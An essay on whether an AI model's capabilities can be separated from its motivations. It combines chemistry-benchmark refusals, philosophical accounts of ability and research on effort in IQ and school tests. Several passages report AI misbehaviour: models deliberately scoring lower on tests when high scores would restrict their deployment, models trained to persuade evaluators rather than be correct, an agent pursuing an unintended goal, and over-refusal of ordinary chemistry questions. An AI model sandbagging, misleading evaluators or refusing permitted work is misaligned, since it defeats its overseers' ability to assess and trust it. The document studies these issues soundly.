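# Whether a trained model's capabilities can be defined independently of its motivations

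## The question and the terms it needs

The capabilities of a trained AI model are what it can do. Its motivations are whatever in the model explains which outcomes it pursues and how much it does to reach them. Developers and regulators generally treat these as two properties, test them differently, and draw separate safety conclusions from each. It is an open question whether this separation is justified, because "what a model can do" may not mean anything definite apart from what the model is trying, or disposed, to do. Versions of this question are much older than AI. Philosophers have argued over what it means for a person to be able to do something, and psychologists have had to decide whether an animal that fails a test is unable or merely unwilling to pass it. Some mathematical definitions of intelligence also refer to goals.

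*onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) put 800 basic chemistry questions to 13 models. Each question gave one molecule as a line of text, in SMILES notation, and asked for something like its molecular weight or its number of rings. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, declined to answer 38 of the questions at the lowest setting of reasoning effort, 60 at the middle setting and 75 at the highest. At higher settings a model writes out more working before it answers, which should help with the arithmetic, but the additional refusals also left more questions on which the model's ability could not be observed.

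Wang and colleagues therefore reported two scores. One counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The other uses the answers of a second model, Claude Opus 5, for the refused questions, and by that score Fable 5 came out strongest at high effort. Neither score is the share of the 800 questions that Fable 5 would have got right if it had answered them all. At high effort, that share could be anywhere from the first score to about 9.4 percentage points above it.

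A model can fail to give the right answer on such a test for at least four reasons. One is that it lacks the knowledge. In another part of the same benchmark, models had to predict whether a reaction would succeed, and more reasoning did not significantly improve their predictions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack the knowledge.

Or training may have made the model refuse. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o refused half of a set of questions on laboratory safety, probably because of its safety training. Some refusals in the study were worded as statements that the model could not answer that type of question, so a model's own words are a poor guide to why it did not answer.

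The model may also have misunderstood the question. When Wang and colleagues asked models how to synthesise various substances, they distinguished refusals from responses that failed to identify the molecule and from responses that confidently described a different one. Finally, the model may be aiming for a low score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

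The four models may get the same mark on the test, but the claim "it can do chemistry" may be true of some and false of others. The claim is false of the model without the knowledge. A chemist interested in what the refusing model has learned would say it can do chemistry, but a customer who needs the answers now would say it can't. The model that mistook the molecule may be good at chemistry but bad at reading one notation, and the claim is too coarse to separate these skills. The claim is quite possibly true of the model aiming low, since choosing wrong answers reliably takes some knowledge of the right ones.

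### What a trained model is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. The weights set how strongly each node in a network acts on the nodes in the next layer. A user supplies a starting text, called a prompt, and the procedure computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next, usually a word or part of a word. Software draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. Researchers use the term "policy" for a rule, like this one, that gives a probability for each action after each history of inputs.

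The output is therefore a sample, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Any claim about what a model can do is implicitly a claim about how often the model does it and under what conditions.

Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. The resulting base model holds a broad range of information. Fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as a computer verifying the answer to a mathematics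 problem, or from human ratings, which move the model towards outputs that people prefer. Much of a model's helpfulness and many of its refusals come from these later stages.

The training stages after pretraining affect capability as well as motivation, so the two cannot be divided by stage. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems makes models better at mathematics and programming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent capability gains to these later stages and to extra computation at the time of use. Training on human ratings can alter skills too. In one experiment the report cites, it made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Every stage also adjusts the same weights, and developers do not set aside some for knowledge and others for aims.

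### Capability, propensity, motivation and trying

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions an evaluator has to fix to make a capability claim specific: the model's version, whether it is a base model or a fine-tuned one, the temperature, the tools it has, and the limit on how much text it may produce. The list does not include what the model is trying to do. The definition therefore appears not to depend on motivation, but that is because it leaves the word "can" unexplained.

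One way to define a capability is as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes this approach because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample or a mistake in extracting the answer from the output. Aggregating results filters out such accidents, but not a consistent habit of refusing, which is also a stable pattern.

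A propensity is how a model tends to behave across situations, as opposed to what it could do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which provides tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism, need for power and the tendency to answer as an expert without being one. They add that capabilities and propensities can combine in many ways.

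Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. They start from a standard model in the theory of testing, in which θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of a question and a (a positive number) how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. With a = 1, an ability two units above the difficulty raises that chance to about 88 per cent, and more ability never lowers it. More of a propensity, however, can lower the chance of success. Suppose a model must choose between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third,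 so both miss the option with the highest expected value. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two logistic curves like the one used for ability, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve approaches 1 and the product reduces to the ability formula.

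In this treatment, capability and propensity have differently shaped curves. More capability never hurts performance, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. This distinction is useful for prediction, but the ability formula has no term for whether the test-taker attempted the question. If an evaluator scores refusals as failures, a model that often refuses receives a lower θ.

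Motivation is narrower than propensity. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, available at *AI Act Documents*, lists model propensities separately from model capabilities. The propensities include power-seeking, discriminatory bias, a tendency to state falsehoods and "lack of performance reliability". Power-seeking looks like the pursuit of an outcome, but unreliable performance does not and could as easily be classed as limited capability.

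Refusals can also be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues found that identifying the same performance-enhancing drugs by registry number instead of SMILES string raised refusals by about 15 percentage points, averaged across models. They interpret the general pattern of refusals as learned associations rather than a uniform notion of chemical risk. Such a refusal is a propensity, but it may hardly count as a motivation.

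In this report, a model tries to reach a result when pursuing that result best explains its behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent (a system that takes actions in an environment) that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. By this definition, the agent was trying to reach that location, although its designers had wanted it to try to collect the coin.

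None of this implies that the model has feelings. We can predict a chess program's next move by saying that it is trying to win a rook, without supposing that it would enjoy having the rook. In its discussion of loss of control, the same review defines the relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and explicitly assumes nothing about consciousness. "Motivation" can be used in the same restricted way, to mean whatever explains the direction and persistence of behaviour, whether that is a represented goal, a trained habit that reliably leads to one outcome, or something nobody has yet described.

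### Three kinds of independence

Capability could be independent of motivation in three senses. Independence by definition means that one can state the capability without mentioning any aim or attempt, as in "gives the right molecular weight for 90 of these 100 molecules, under this prompt and these settings". Independence by variation means that either can change while the other stays fixed. For example, an agent that heads for the coin and another that heads for the coin's old location could be equally good at getting through the level. Independence by measurement means that one can measure the capability without assuming anything about motivation, as one can check a pocket calculator's sums without considering whether it tried.

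A capability can have one of these kinds of independence without having the others. A weightlifter's limit is roughly the weight she lifts when she tries her hardest. This definition mentions trying, so her limit lacks independence by definition. It still has independence by variation, because a year of training can raise it without changing her wish to win, and she can lose interest overnight without losing any strength. Measuring her limit requires an assumption about her motivation, because a coach who watches her lift 80 kilograms learns only that she can lift at least 80 unless he also assumes that she was trying.

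One could define a model's chemistry capability as its share of right answers on the 800 questions, with refusals counted as wrong. This definition mentions no aim, and measuring the capability only requires counting. But independence by variation fails, at least for any motivation that bears on answering. If further training gives the model an aim that leads it to decline more chemistry questions, its capability under this definition falls with each refusal, even if it has forgotten nothing.

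One could instead say that a model has a capability if its weights encode the relevant facts and procedures. This definition also doesn't mention the model's aims, which could change while its knowledge stayed the same. But if our only test is a list of questions, we can't treat a failure as missing knowledge without assuming that the model tried to answer.

The definitions of some capabilities that matter for safety explicitly mention goals. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deception as inducing false beliefs "in pursuit of some goal". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) counts autonomy among harm-enabling capabilities and explains it as sustained goal-directed action without human intervention. Both definitions allow the goal to vary, but they require the model to be able to have one and act on it, which is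 more than the molecular-weight example requires.

Separate test scores for capability and safety do not by themselves give independence by measurement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rates models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry by their accuracy on one group of tests, and their safety by how often they refuse on another. Llama-3.1-8b refused 92.7 per cent of the harmful requests on one refusal test. Accuracy measures a model's knowledge only so far as the model tried to answer the knowledge questions, and this is least certain for the models that refuse most.

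### Why safety judgments depend on the answer

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot do a certain harm, or because it would not. *SysAdmin* (2026) holds that a loss of human control over AI requires both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control, so the absence of either would be enough for safety. In practice the two arguments depend on each other. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's deployed models posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this judgment and agreed, but thought that one of the models, Claude Opus 4, could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious. METR still considered this unlikely,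 given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's "limited capabilities", so its judgment about the model's propensities rested partly on a claim about its capabilities.

Claims of that second kind usually rest on tests, and a test only works if the model attempts it. The European code at *AI Act Documents* requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation must also reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance, and developers must employ enough engineers to find refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". The word "artificially" implies that the refusal hides a true level of capability. That is easy to believe of Fable 5 and its 75 unanswered questions, because a change of prompt or a little further training might well produce the answers. It is harder to say what the true level would be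 for a model whose failures nobody can trace to a refusal, a misreading or a gap in its knowledge.

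## Ability as success when one tries

A coach might define a weightlifter's limit as what she lifts when she tries her hardest. Philosophers have tried to define every ability in this way. The modern debate starts with G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), which discusses a moral theory in which whether an act is right depends on how its consequences compare with those of the other acts the person could have done. Moore therefore needed a meaning for "could", and he suggested that a person could have done another act if she would have done it had she chosen to.

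Moore's definition appealed to people who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. If determinism is true, it seems nobody could ever have acted otherwise. But a statement about what someone would have done if she had chosen differently can be true in a deterministic world. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) explains that anyone who accepts Moore's definition can therefore keep both determinism and the ability to act otherwise.

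Later writers stretched the definition to cover abilities of every kind, and most of them replaced choosing with trying. People do some things without choosing to beforehand, and a deliberate choice can spoil a skilled performance, as Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts. Trying is less demanding. On the usual understanding, a person who tries to do something is simply doing, on purpose, whatever she thinks it takes. The result is known as the conditional analysis:

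S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X.

Philosophers commonly use Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals to decide whether the right-hand side is true. We consider the possible situations in which S tries, pick the one most like the actual situation, and check whether S does X there. S can meet this condition without actually trying or wanting to try. A swimmer who hates cold water and will never enter the bay can still swim across it if an attempt would get her to the other side.

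### Trying and missing

J. L. Austin raised a difficulty for the conditional analysis in his lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956). A good golfer misses an easy putt and reasonably says that he could have holed it. But the closest situation in which he tries is the actual one, and there he missed, so the analysis implies that he could not have holed it.

The usual reply distinguishes two kinds of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates them with a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, meaning that she is in a position to do it now. She keeps only the general ability when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. A defender of the conditional analysis can say that the golfer had the general ability to hole such putts but lacked the specific ability to hole this one,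 and that the analysis was only ever about specific abilities. This reply is consistent, but the golfer presumably meant that he could have holed that very putt.

The distinction is more convincing for abilities that something outside the person blocks. Suppose I could break a vase by dropping it, but someone has covered it in bubble wrap that I cannot remove, so I would fail if I tried. Philosophers call the wrapping a mask, because it seems to hide my ability without destroying it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, reply that I have lost the specific ability to break the vase right now but kept the general one. On their definition, a person has a general ability to do something if they have the specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal situations. The proportion depends on the task. For a difficult three-point shot, success half the time may be enough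 for Stephen Curry to have the general ability.

It is less clear what "normal" means here. Kittle imagines a woman who asks her brother whether their frail father is able to walk to the car, less than 50 metres away over a flat driveway. She is asking about that short walk, not about hills or 40 minutes of walking. In another of Kittle's cases, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. No settled idea of normal conditions for memorising cards covers them both. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions often fix the conditions. If so, a claim of general ability is incomplete until we know which conditions the speaker has in mind. Those conditions might include the fears and wishes of the person whose ability is being discussed.

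Michael Fara and others instead responded to masks by proposing that an ability to do X is a disposition to do X when one tries. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. Conditionals therefore fail for fragility too, so the problem may be with conditionals. The philosopher Randolph Clarke objected that if something beyond my control would defeat my attempt, I may keep the disposition, but it isn't up to me whether I do X. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, add that the dispositional view shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis it was meant to replace.

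### Possibility without trying

Linguists and logicians mostly start from possibility rather than from trying. In the account developed by David Lewis (1976) and Angelika Kratzer (1977), "S can do X" means that S's doing X is compatible with certain facts, and the conversation determines which facts. For example, Jane can ride her bike if the relevant facts are her body and her training, but not if they also include the theft of her bike. If this account were right, one could define an ability without mentioning an attempt, a choice or a wish, so abilities would be independent of motivation by definition.

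The possibility account has a problem with lucky successes. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, offers to take her parent's turn and says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. On the possibility account, her claim is true because hitting the bullseye is compatible with the facts about her arm, the dart and the board. Mandelkern and colleagues instead judge her claim to be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

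Restricting the account to situations in which nothing abnormal happens would exclude some things people can do. Susie can utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", even though a small child's saying so would be at least as abnormal as a lucky bullseye. The conditional analysis easily separates the two cases, because Susie would utter the sentence if she tried, whereas nobody can say that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

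Anthony Kenny gave a more formal argument in the 1970s. I can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack on request, but I can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. Yet if there is a possible situation in which I pick a red or black card, the card in that situation is either red or black, so either picking red is possible or picking black is. The possibility account therefore implies that I have at least one of these abilities, though I seem to lack both. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Ability and Possibility* that many of the account's problems come from treating even an accidental performance as proof of the ability.

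Philosophers still disagree about how much luck an ability allows. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, argues from our judgments of probability. Suppose Ginger makes 10 per cent of her free throws, and a coach choosing among five players asks how likely it is that Ginger can make this one. The natural answer is 10 per cent. The chance that she will make it is lower, since the coach may choose someone else, and it is certain that her making it is possible. So our judgments about "can" follow the chance of success given an attempt. Likewise, if Susie hits one bullseye in a thousand throws, the chance that she can hit one now is one in a thousand. If ability required control, that chance would be zero. Mandelkern concludes that a lucky hit can show that Susie was able to hit the bullseye on that occasion, but not that she has a general ability to hit it.

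Santorio's account in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* excludes luck. It sounds odd to say that Ava is able to win a fair lottery, and equally odd to say that she is unable to. On this account, "able" presupposes that if the outcome comes about, some state of the subject is enough to bring it about in suitable circumstances. For an expert darts player, that state is her intention to throw. The account also applies without adjustment to steel that is able to withstand 100 tons of pressure, although steel has no intentions. A general account of ability may therefore not need to mention aims, but when a person exercises an ability by intending something, the relevant state is that intention.

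### The person who cannot try

The most damaging objection concerns someone who would succeed if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1964 that the conditional analysis leaves open whether the person is able to try, and Keith Lehrer gave the standard example in 1968. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets. They remind him of drops of blood and horrify him so much that he can't reach for one. His hands work, so if he had tried to take a sweet, he would have taken it. The conditional analysis therefore implies that Larry can take one, although most people would say that he can't.

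Replacing "tried" with another word doesn't help much. Donald Davidson proposed that a person can do X if she does it whenever she has beliefs and desires that give her a reason to. But Larry's phobia keeps him from having the desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

In 1967 Chisholm instead added the condition that nothing is already causing the person not to try. Kittle shows that this is too weak. Suppose it is undetermined whether Kasumi will get a phone call telling her she has won a car in a draw she has never heard of, and the chance that she will is 0.01 per cent. The call doesn't come. If she had tried to confirm her details a minute later, she would have secured the car, and nothing beforehand ruled out her trying, but it still wasn't in her power to claim a prize she knew nothing about.

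Mandelkern and colleagues offer a more elaborate repair, the act conditional analysis:

S can do X if and only if some action A is practically available to S, and S would do X if S tried to do A.

The action S tries need not be X itself. In a version of Austin's golfer example, the golfer aims to the left of a tree and loses the shot to a freak gust of wind. On this account, he could have made the shot if aiming to the right was available to him and would have worked. Similarly, if someone has crossed a lift's wires for the second and third floors, a passenger who tries to reach the second floor will arrive at the third. She can still reach the second, because pressing the other button would take her there.

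This account depends on which actions count as available. Roughly, an action is available if S could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of avoiding X. Suppose Lizzie is on a falling plane where one of 100 buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, and she doesn't know which is which. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and she says "I can!", they will rightly blame her later. She could press the right button, but she couldn't reasonably decide on it. An onlooker who knows that it is button seven may still say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot, since she only has to press seven. Mandelkern and colleagues accept both readings, one relative to what Lizzie knows and the other relative to all the facts.

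Mandelkern later found a difficulty in deciding how to divide up the actions. With ten buttons, the chance that Jim can engage the autopilot is one in ten if we count only "engage the autopilot" as an available action, and 100% if we count pressing each button as a separate action. Both answers are natural. But if we group the buttons in pairs ("press one or two", "press three or four"), the chance is one half, and Mandelkern cannot read the question that way.

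Mandelkern and colleagues say that taking a sweet isn't available to Larry, since he couldn't reasonably decide to take one. Kittle replies with a Larry who doesn't know about his phobia. This Larry can deliberate and decide to take a sweet, but he still can't try. In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace describe a similar case, in which a therapist has misled a patient about her own condition. They think the best reply is to judge availability by all the facts, including the phobia. But the analysis was supposed to explain which simple actions, such as reaching out a hand, a person is able to perform, and this reply takes that for granted.

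Kittle believes that adding more conditions won't fix this. If trying to do something is just acting with a certain purpose, then asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question about ability. If an added condition doesn't explain what it is to be able to try, cases like Larry's will return. If it does, it already explains ability, and the conditional is unnecessary. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify how we use "can", not to reduce ability to something else, and some circularity is tolerable for that purpose. It is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to define ability without relying on facts about motivation.

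### What an attempt changes

The conditional analysis makes abilities partly independent of motivation. Its definition of ability mentions trying, so the independence isn't definitional in the strict sense. But the analysis only supposes that S tries, so what S actually wants doesn't affect whether S has the ability. Two equally strong swimmers can both cross the bay, even if one wants to and the other never will. The same kind of definition can be applied to other things that may or may not make an attempt, and at least one recent definition of what a machine-learning model can do takes this form.

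We can safely suppose that the reluctant swimmer tries, because very little about her would have to change, and a small bet might persuade her. Larry would try only if he lost his phobia, so the conditional describes what a man without the phobia would do. We might accept this and say that Larry has the ability in a non-psychological sense, which concerns his hands and his skill. Curing him would then leave his ability unchanged, and ability would stay independent of motivation. Or we might say, as we ordinarily do, that the phobia makes him unable. A cure would then give him a new ability by changing only his aversion, and we couldn't say what Larry is able to do without saying something about what he can bring himself to attempt.

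In everyday speech, even a person's own decision can count as a reason he isn't able to do something. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine John, who turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he isn't able to come because he is going to a film. Only his own decision prevents him, but there is a natural sense in which what he says is true. His host can answer that of course he is able to come, he just has to skip the film, and that sounds true as well.

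## Effort and incentives in tests of animals and people

The conditional analysis lets a philosopher suppose that someone tries, but a psychologist who wants to measure an ability has to get the subject to try, or find a way to tell whether it did. Work with animals made this problem hard to ignore, because researchers can't instruct an animal to do its best.

### Rats that learned without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, psychologists at the University of California, ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions once a day and counted their wrong turns. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes three of the groups they tested. The first found food at the end of the maze every day, the second never did, and the third did only from the eleventh day on.

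The third group's wrong turns fell by more than half between day 11 and day 12, and it then did at least as well as the rats that had always been fed. The third group had only one rewarded run before this improvement, because it first reached food at the end of its run on day 11. A single run could hardly have taught the rats 14 turns, so they must have learned much of the route during the ten days without food, when their scores gave little sign of it. This is evidence against the view, held by many psychologists of the time, that animals learn only when a reward strengthens what they have just done. If that view were right, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had from day 1.

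Tolman called this latent learning, and concluded that reward affects performance rather than learning. The experiment shows more firmly that reward affects performance than that learning doesn't depend on it, because the unfed rats also improved a little, and something other than food, such as getting out of the maze, may have rewarded them. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the claim that such experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. He also objected to textbooks that treat Tolman's "cognitive map", a mental layout of the maze, as the only possible explanation. In a famous 1946 experiment used as evidence for such maps, Tolman's rats seemed to choose a shortcut they had never travelled, but only a few of the 46 later experiments covered in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*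 (2026) reproduced the main result.

A test on day 10 alone would still have underestimated what the third group knew. Their scores improved overnight once they were given food, too quickly for them to have learned the maze in the meantime. The rats that never got food may have known nearly as much, but they had no reason to avoid the dead ends.

Giving every animal the same reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the same reward apparently doesn't motivate them all equally. In another experiment that Ormrod recounts, rats that had been running a maze for bran mash, a favourite food, began to find sunflower seeds there instead. They slowed down until they were slower than rats that had been getting sunflower seeds all along.

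### Competence and maximum performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction central to the study of language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the actual use of it. Performance also depends on memory limits, distraction, slips, and shifts of attention and interest. Most English speakers stumble over the sentence "The nurse the doctor the patient sued trained resigned," but with a pencil they can work out that the patient sued the doctor, the doctor trained the nurse, and the nurse resigned. In Chomsky's view, their grammar allows the sentence, but their memory is too limited to process it easily.

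Competence in this sense is knowledge, not quite an ability. Chomsky later gave the example of a man who loses his speech to Parkinson's disease and regains it with a drug, but knows his language throughout. Competence is therefore independent of motivation by definition, since a person can know a grammar without wanting to use it. But no score measures competence directly. A linguist has to infer it from what people say and which sentences they accept, using a theory about what else interfered. A careless theorist can dismiss any inconvenient failure as a matter of performance.

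Lee Cronbach made a distinction that is easier to use in practice in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949). Some tests measure a person's maximum performance, the best she can do, and others measure her typical performance, what she usually does. Ability tests belong to the first group and most personality tests to the second. A tester can observe both kinds of performance, but maximum performance is what a person does when she is trying hard, so its definition includes motivation, as the definition of the weightlifter's limit did.

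People's performance in a test can be a poor guide to their usual performance. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared how fast supermarket cashiers scanned items in a short test they knew about with how fast they scanned in ordinary work, which the tills recorded. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so a manager couldn't safely use the test to identify the quickest cashiers on a normal day.

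Chaz Firestone applied Chomsky's distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). When a machine fails at something people do easily, he argued, we should first ask whether the test kept it from showing what it can do. For example, image-recognition systems gave confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to people, which seemed to show that the systems saw the world very differently from people. But people normally label a picture in any words they like, while the machines had to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the machine's possible labels and asked which one it had chosen, people guessed correctly much more often than chance. Firestone proposed giving people and machines similar constraints before comparing them.

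None of the obstacles in this example is a lack of effort. Competence and performance can differ because of poor eyesight, a bad answer format or a small memory, as well as motivation. Removing one obstacle leaves the others in place, so a larger reward will not help someone who can't read the questions.

### Paying people to take IQ tests

Intelligence tests are meant to measure a person's maximum performance. One manual for the Wechsler test for children tells examiners to respond to "I can't" with encouragement such as "Just try it", and test designers put easy questions first to keep up morale. Edward Thorndike, a pioneer of mental testing, conceded that all such measurements assume the person is trying as hard as he can, although testers rarely know whether he is.

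Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, tried to find out how often the assumption fails. They pooled experiments that randomly assigned people to take an IQ test with or without a material reward for doing well. Across 46 samples and 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the rest. Large rewards also seemed to raise scores far more than small ones. They inferred that a high score requires both intelligence and motivation, whereas a low score may come from a lack of either.

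Part of this evidence was fraudulent. One of the pooled studies, published by Stephen Breuning and a co-author in 1978, reported that rewards of record albums, sports tickets and portable radios raised the IQ scores of high-school students in special education. In 1987, a government inquiry found that Breuning had fabricated results in other research. The psychologist Russell Warne later gathered evidence against the 1978 study too, and the journal retracted it. Warne (2025) reports in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* that the study supplied almost a quarter of the pooled data.

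Duckworth and her co-authors repeated their analysis without it, and the average effect dropped from 0.64 to 0.47, which was still statistically significant. But as Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains, all four of their statistical checks now gave strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.16, or 2.4 IQ points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. They retracted the paper in May 2025.

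The fraud probably also exaggerated the contrast between low and high scorers, since Breuning's supposed subjects were in special education and would have counted as low scorers. Warne has a conflict of interest because he is chief scientist of a company that sells an online IQ test, but the corrected figures come from Duckworth and her co-authors.

Newer experiments are consistent with the lower figure. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022) ran three randomised trials of payments for good scores, with 1,201 adults in all. No single trial found a significant effect, and the combined estimate was 0.17 standard deviations, about 2.5 IQ points. Larger payments raised scores no more than smaller ones.

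In three further studies, with 3,007 people, Bates and Gignac found a correlation of about 0.28 between people's scores and the effort they reported. This could mean that effort raises scores, or that people who found the test easy felt afterwards that they had made a good effort.

In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) tried to separate these explanations. In the first of three studies, 393 adults rated their effort before and after a 90-second reasoning test. Scores correlated 0.24 with the ratings made afterwards but only 0.03 with those made beforehand. This suggests that much of the usual correlation comes from people judging their effort by how well they did.

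In the second study, 500 adults took two versions of a test in which they had to imagine folding paper. Before the second version, Bates offered a randomly chosen half of them £2 for beating their first score. Because the offer was random, it couldn't depend on ability. If it affects scores only through effort, then dividing its effect on scores by its effect on effort gives the effect of effort on scores, a method called instrumental variables. The offer raised the effort people said they would make, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero, at 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of effort.

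A third study, with 1,237 people, was less conclusive, with an estimate of 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.62). Bates counts this as another null result and proposes a "central dogma of cognition", according to which effort can direct mental resources but can't make them work better. The interval is too wide to support that, because it includes both zero and effects of up to nine IQ points for each standard deviation of effort. The effort that people stated before the second test also correlated 0.36 with their scores on it. Bates's explanation for such correlations may still apply, because people had already taken the first test and knew roughly how it had gone.

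The participants were also unlikely to be slacking, since they were paid volunteers and, in the first study, rated their effort after the test at an average of 21.6 out of 25. Encouraging people who are already trying may add little, even if someone who wasn't trying would gain a lot. *Maximum effort may not be required for valid intelligence test score interpretations* (2019) likewise argues that a score can be valid without all-out effort.

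### Surprise payments in schools

School tests that have no consequences for the student are a harder case. One example is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that governments use to compare school systems. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave 25 PISA mathematics questions to high-school students in the United States and Shanghai. Just before the test, some of the American students received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for each question they did not get right. The Shanghai students had a similar offer in Chinese currency. Because the money came as a surprise, nobody could study for it, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

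The American students did substantially better with the money. They attempted more questions, especially late in the test, and got more of them right. The students in Shanghai, whose scores were already higher, did about the same with or without it. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that an improvement like the American students' would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the PISA mathematics ranking.

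Sally Sadoff, a co-author, told The Hechinger Report that gaps between countries reflect a combination of ability and motivation. Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, disagreed that leaving out payments distorts the comparisons. The experiment shows that some American students were better at mathematics than their unpaid scores indicated. The Shanghai result is harder to interpret. The students may have been trying as hard as they could without payment, but they may also have cared less about the money or had fewer marks left to gain.

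When an incentive fails to raise a score, the score may already have been at its maximum, or the incentive may not have produced more effort. Even a well-designed payment may leave a tester unsure which explanation is right. Payments often have weak effects in other settings too. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, collected 1,568 estimates from economics and found that, after correction for publication bias, the effects in field experiments were zero or tiny.

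### Telling guesses from attempts

Computerised tests provide another kind of evidence, because they record how long each answer takes. A student who answers a long word problem in two seconds can't have read it. Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong (2005) set a minimum time for each question and measured effort as the share of questions on which a student took at least that long. Silm, Pedaste and Täht (2020) compared this approach with questionnaires in a meta-analysis. Effort correlated with scores at about 0.7 when researchers inferred it from response times, and much less strongly when students reported it themselves. Part of this difference is to be expected, because students who answer without reading will score near chance whatever they know.

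Testers can build response times into the scoring. Wise and Christine DeMars (2006) added a term for effort to the standard ability formula. In a simplified form, their model is:

P(success) = E / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) + (1 − E) / m

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the sharpness of the question. E is 1 if the answer took at least the minimum time and 0 if it came faster, and m is the number of options. For a serious attempt (E = 1), the second term is zero and the usual formula applies. For a rapid guess (E = 0), the first term is zero and everyone has a one in m chance of success.

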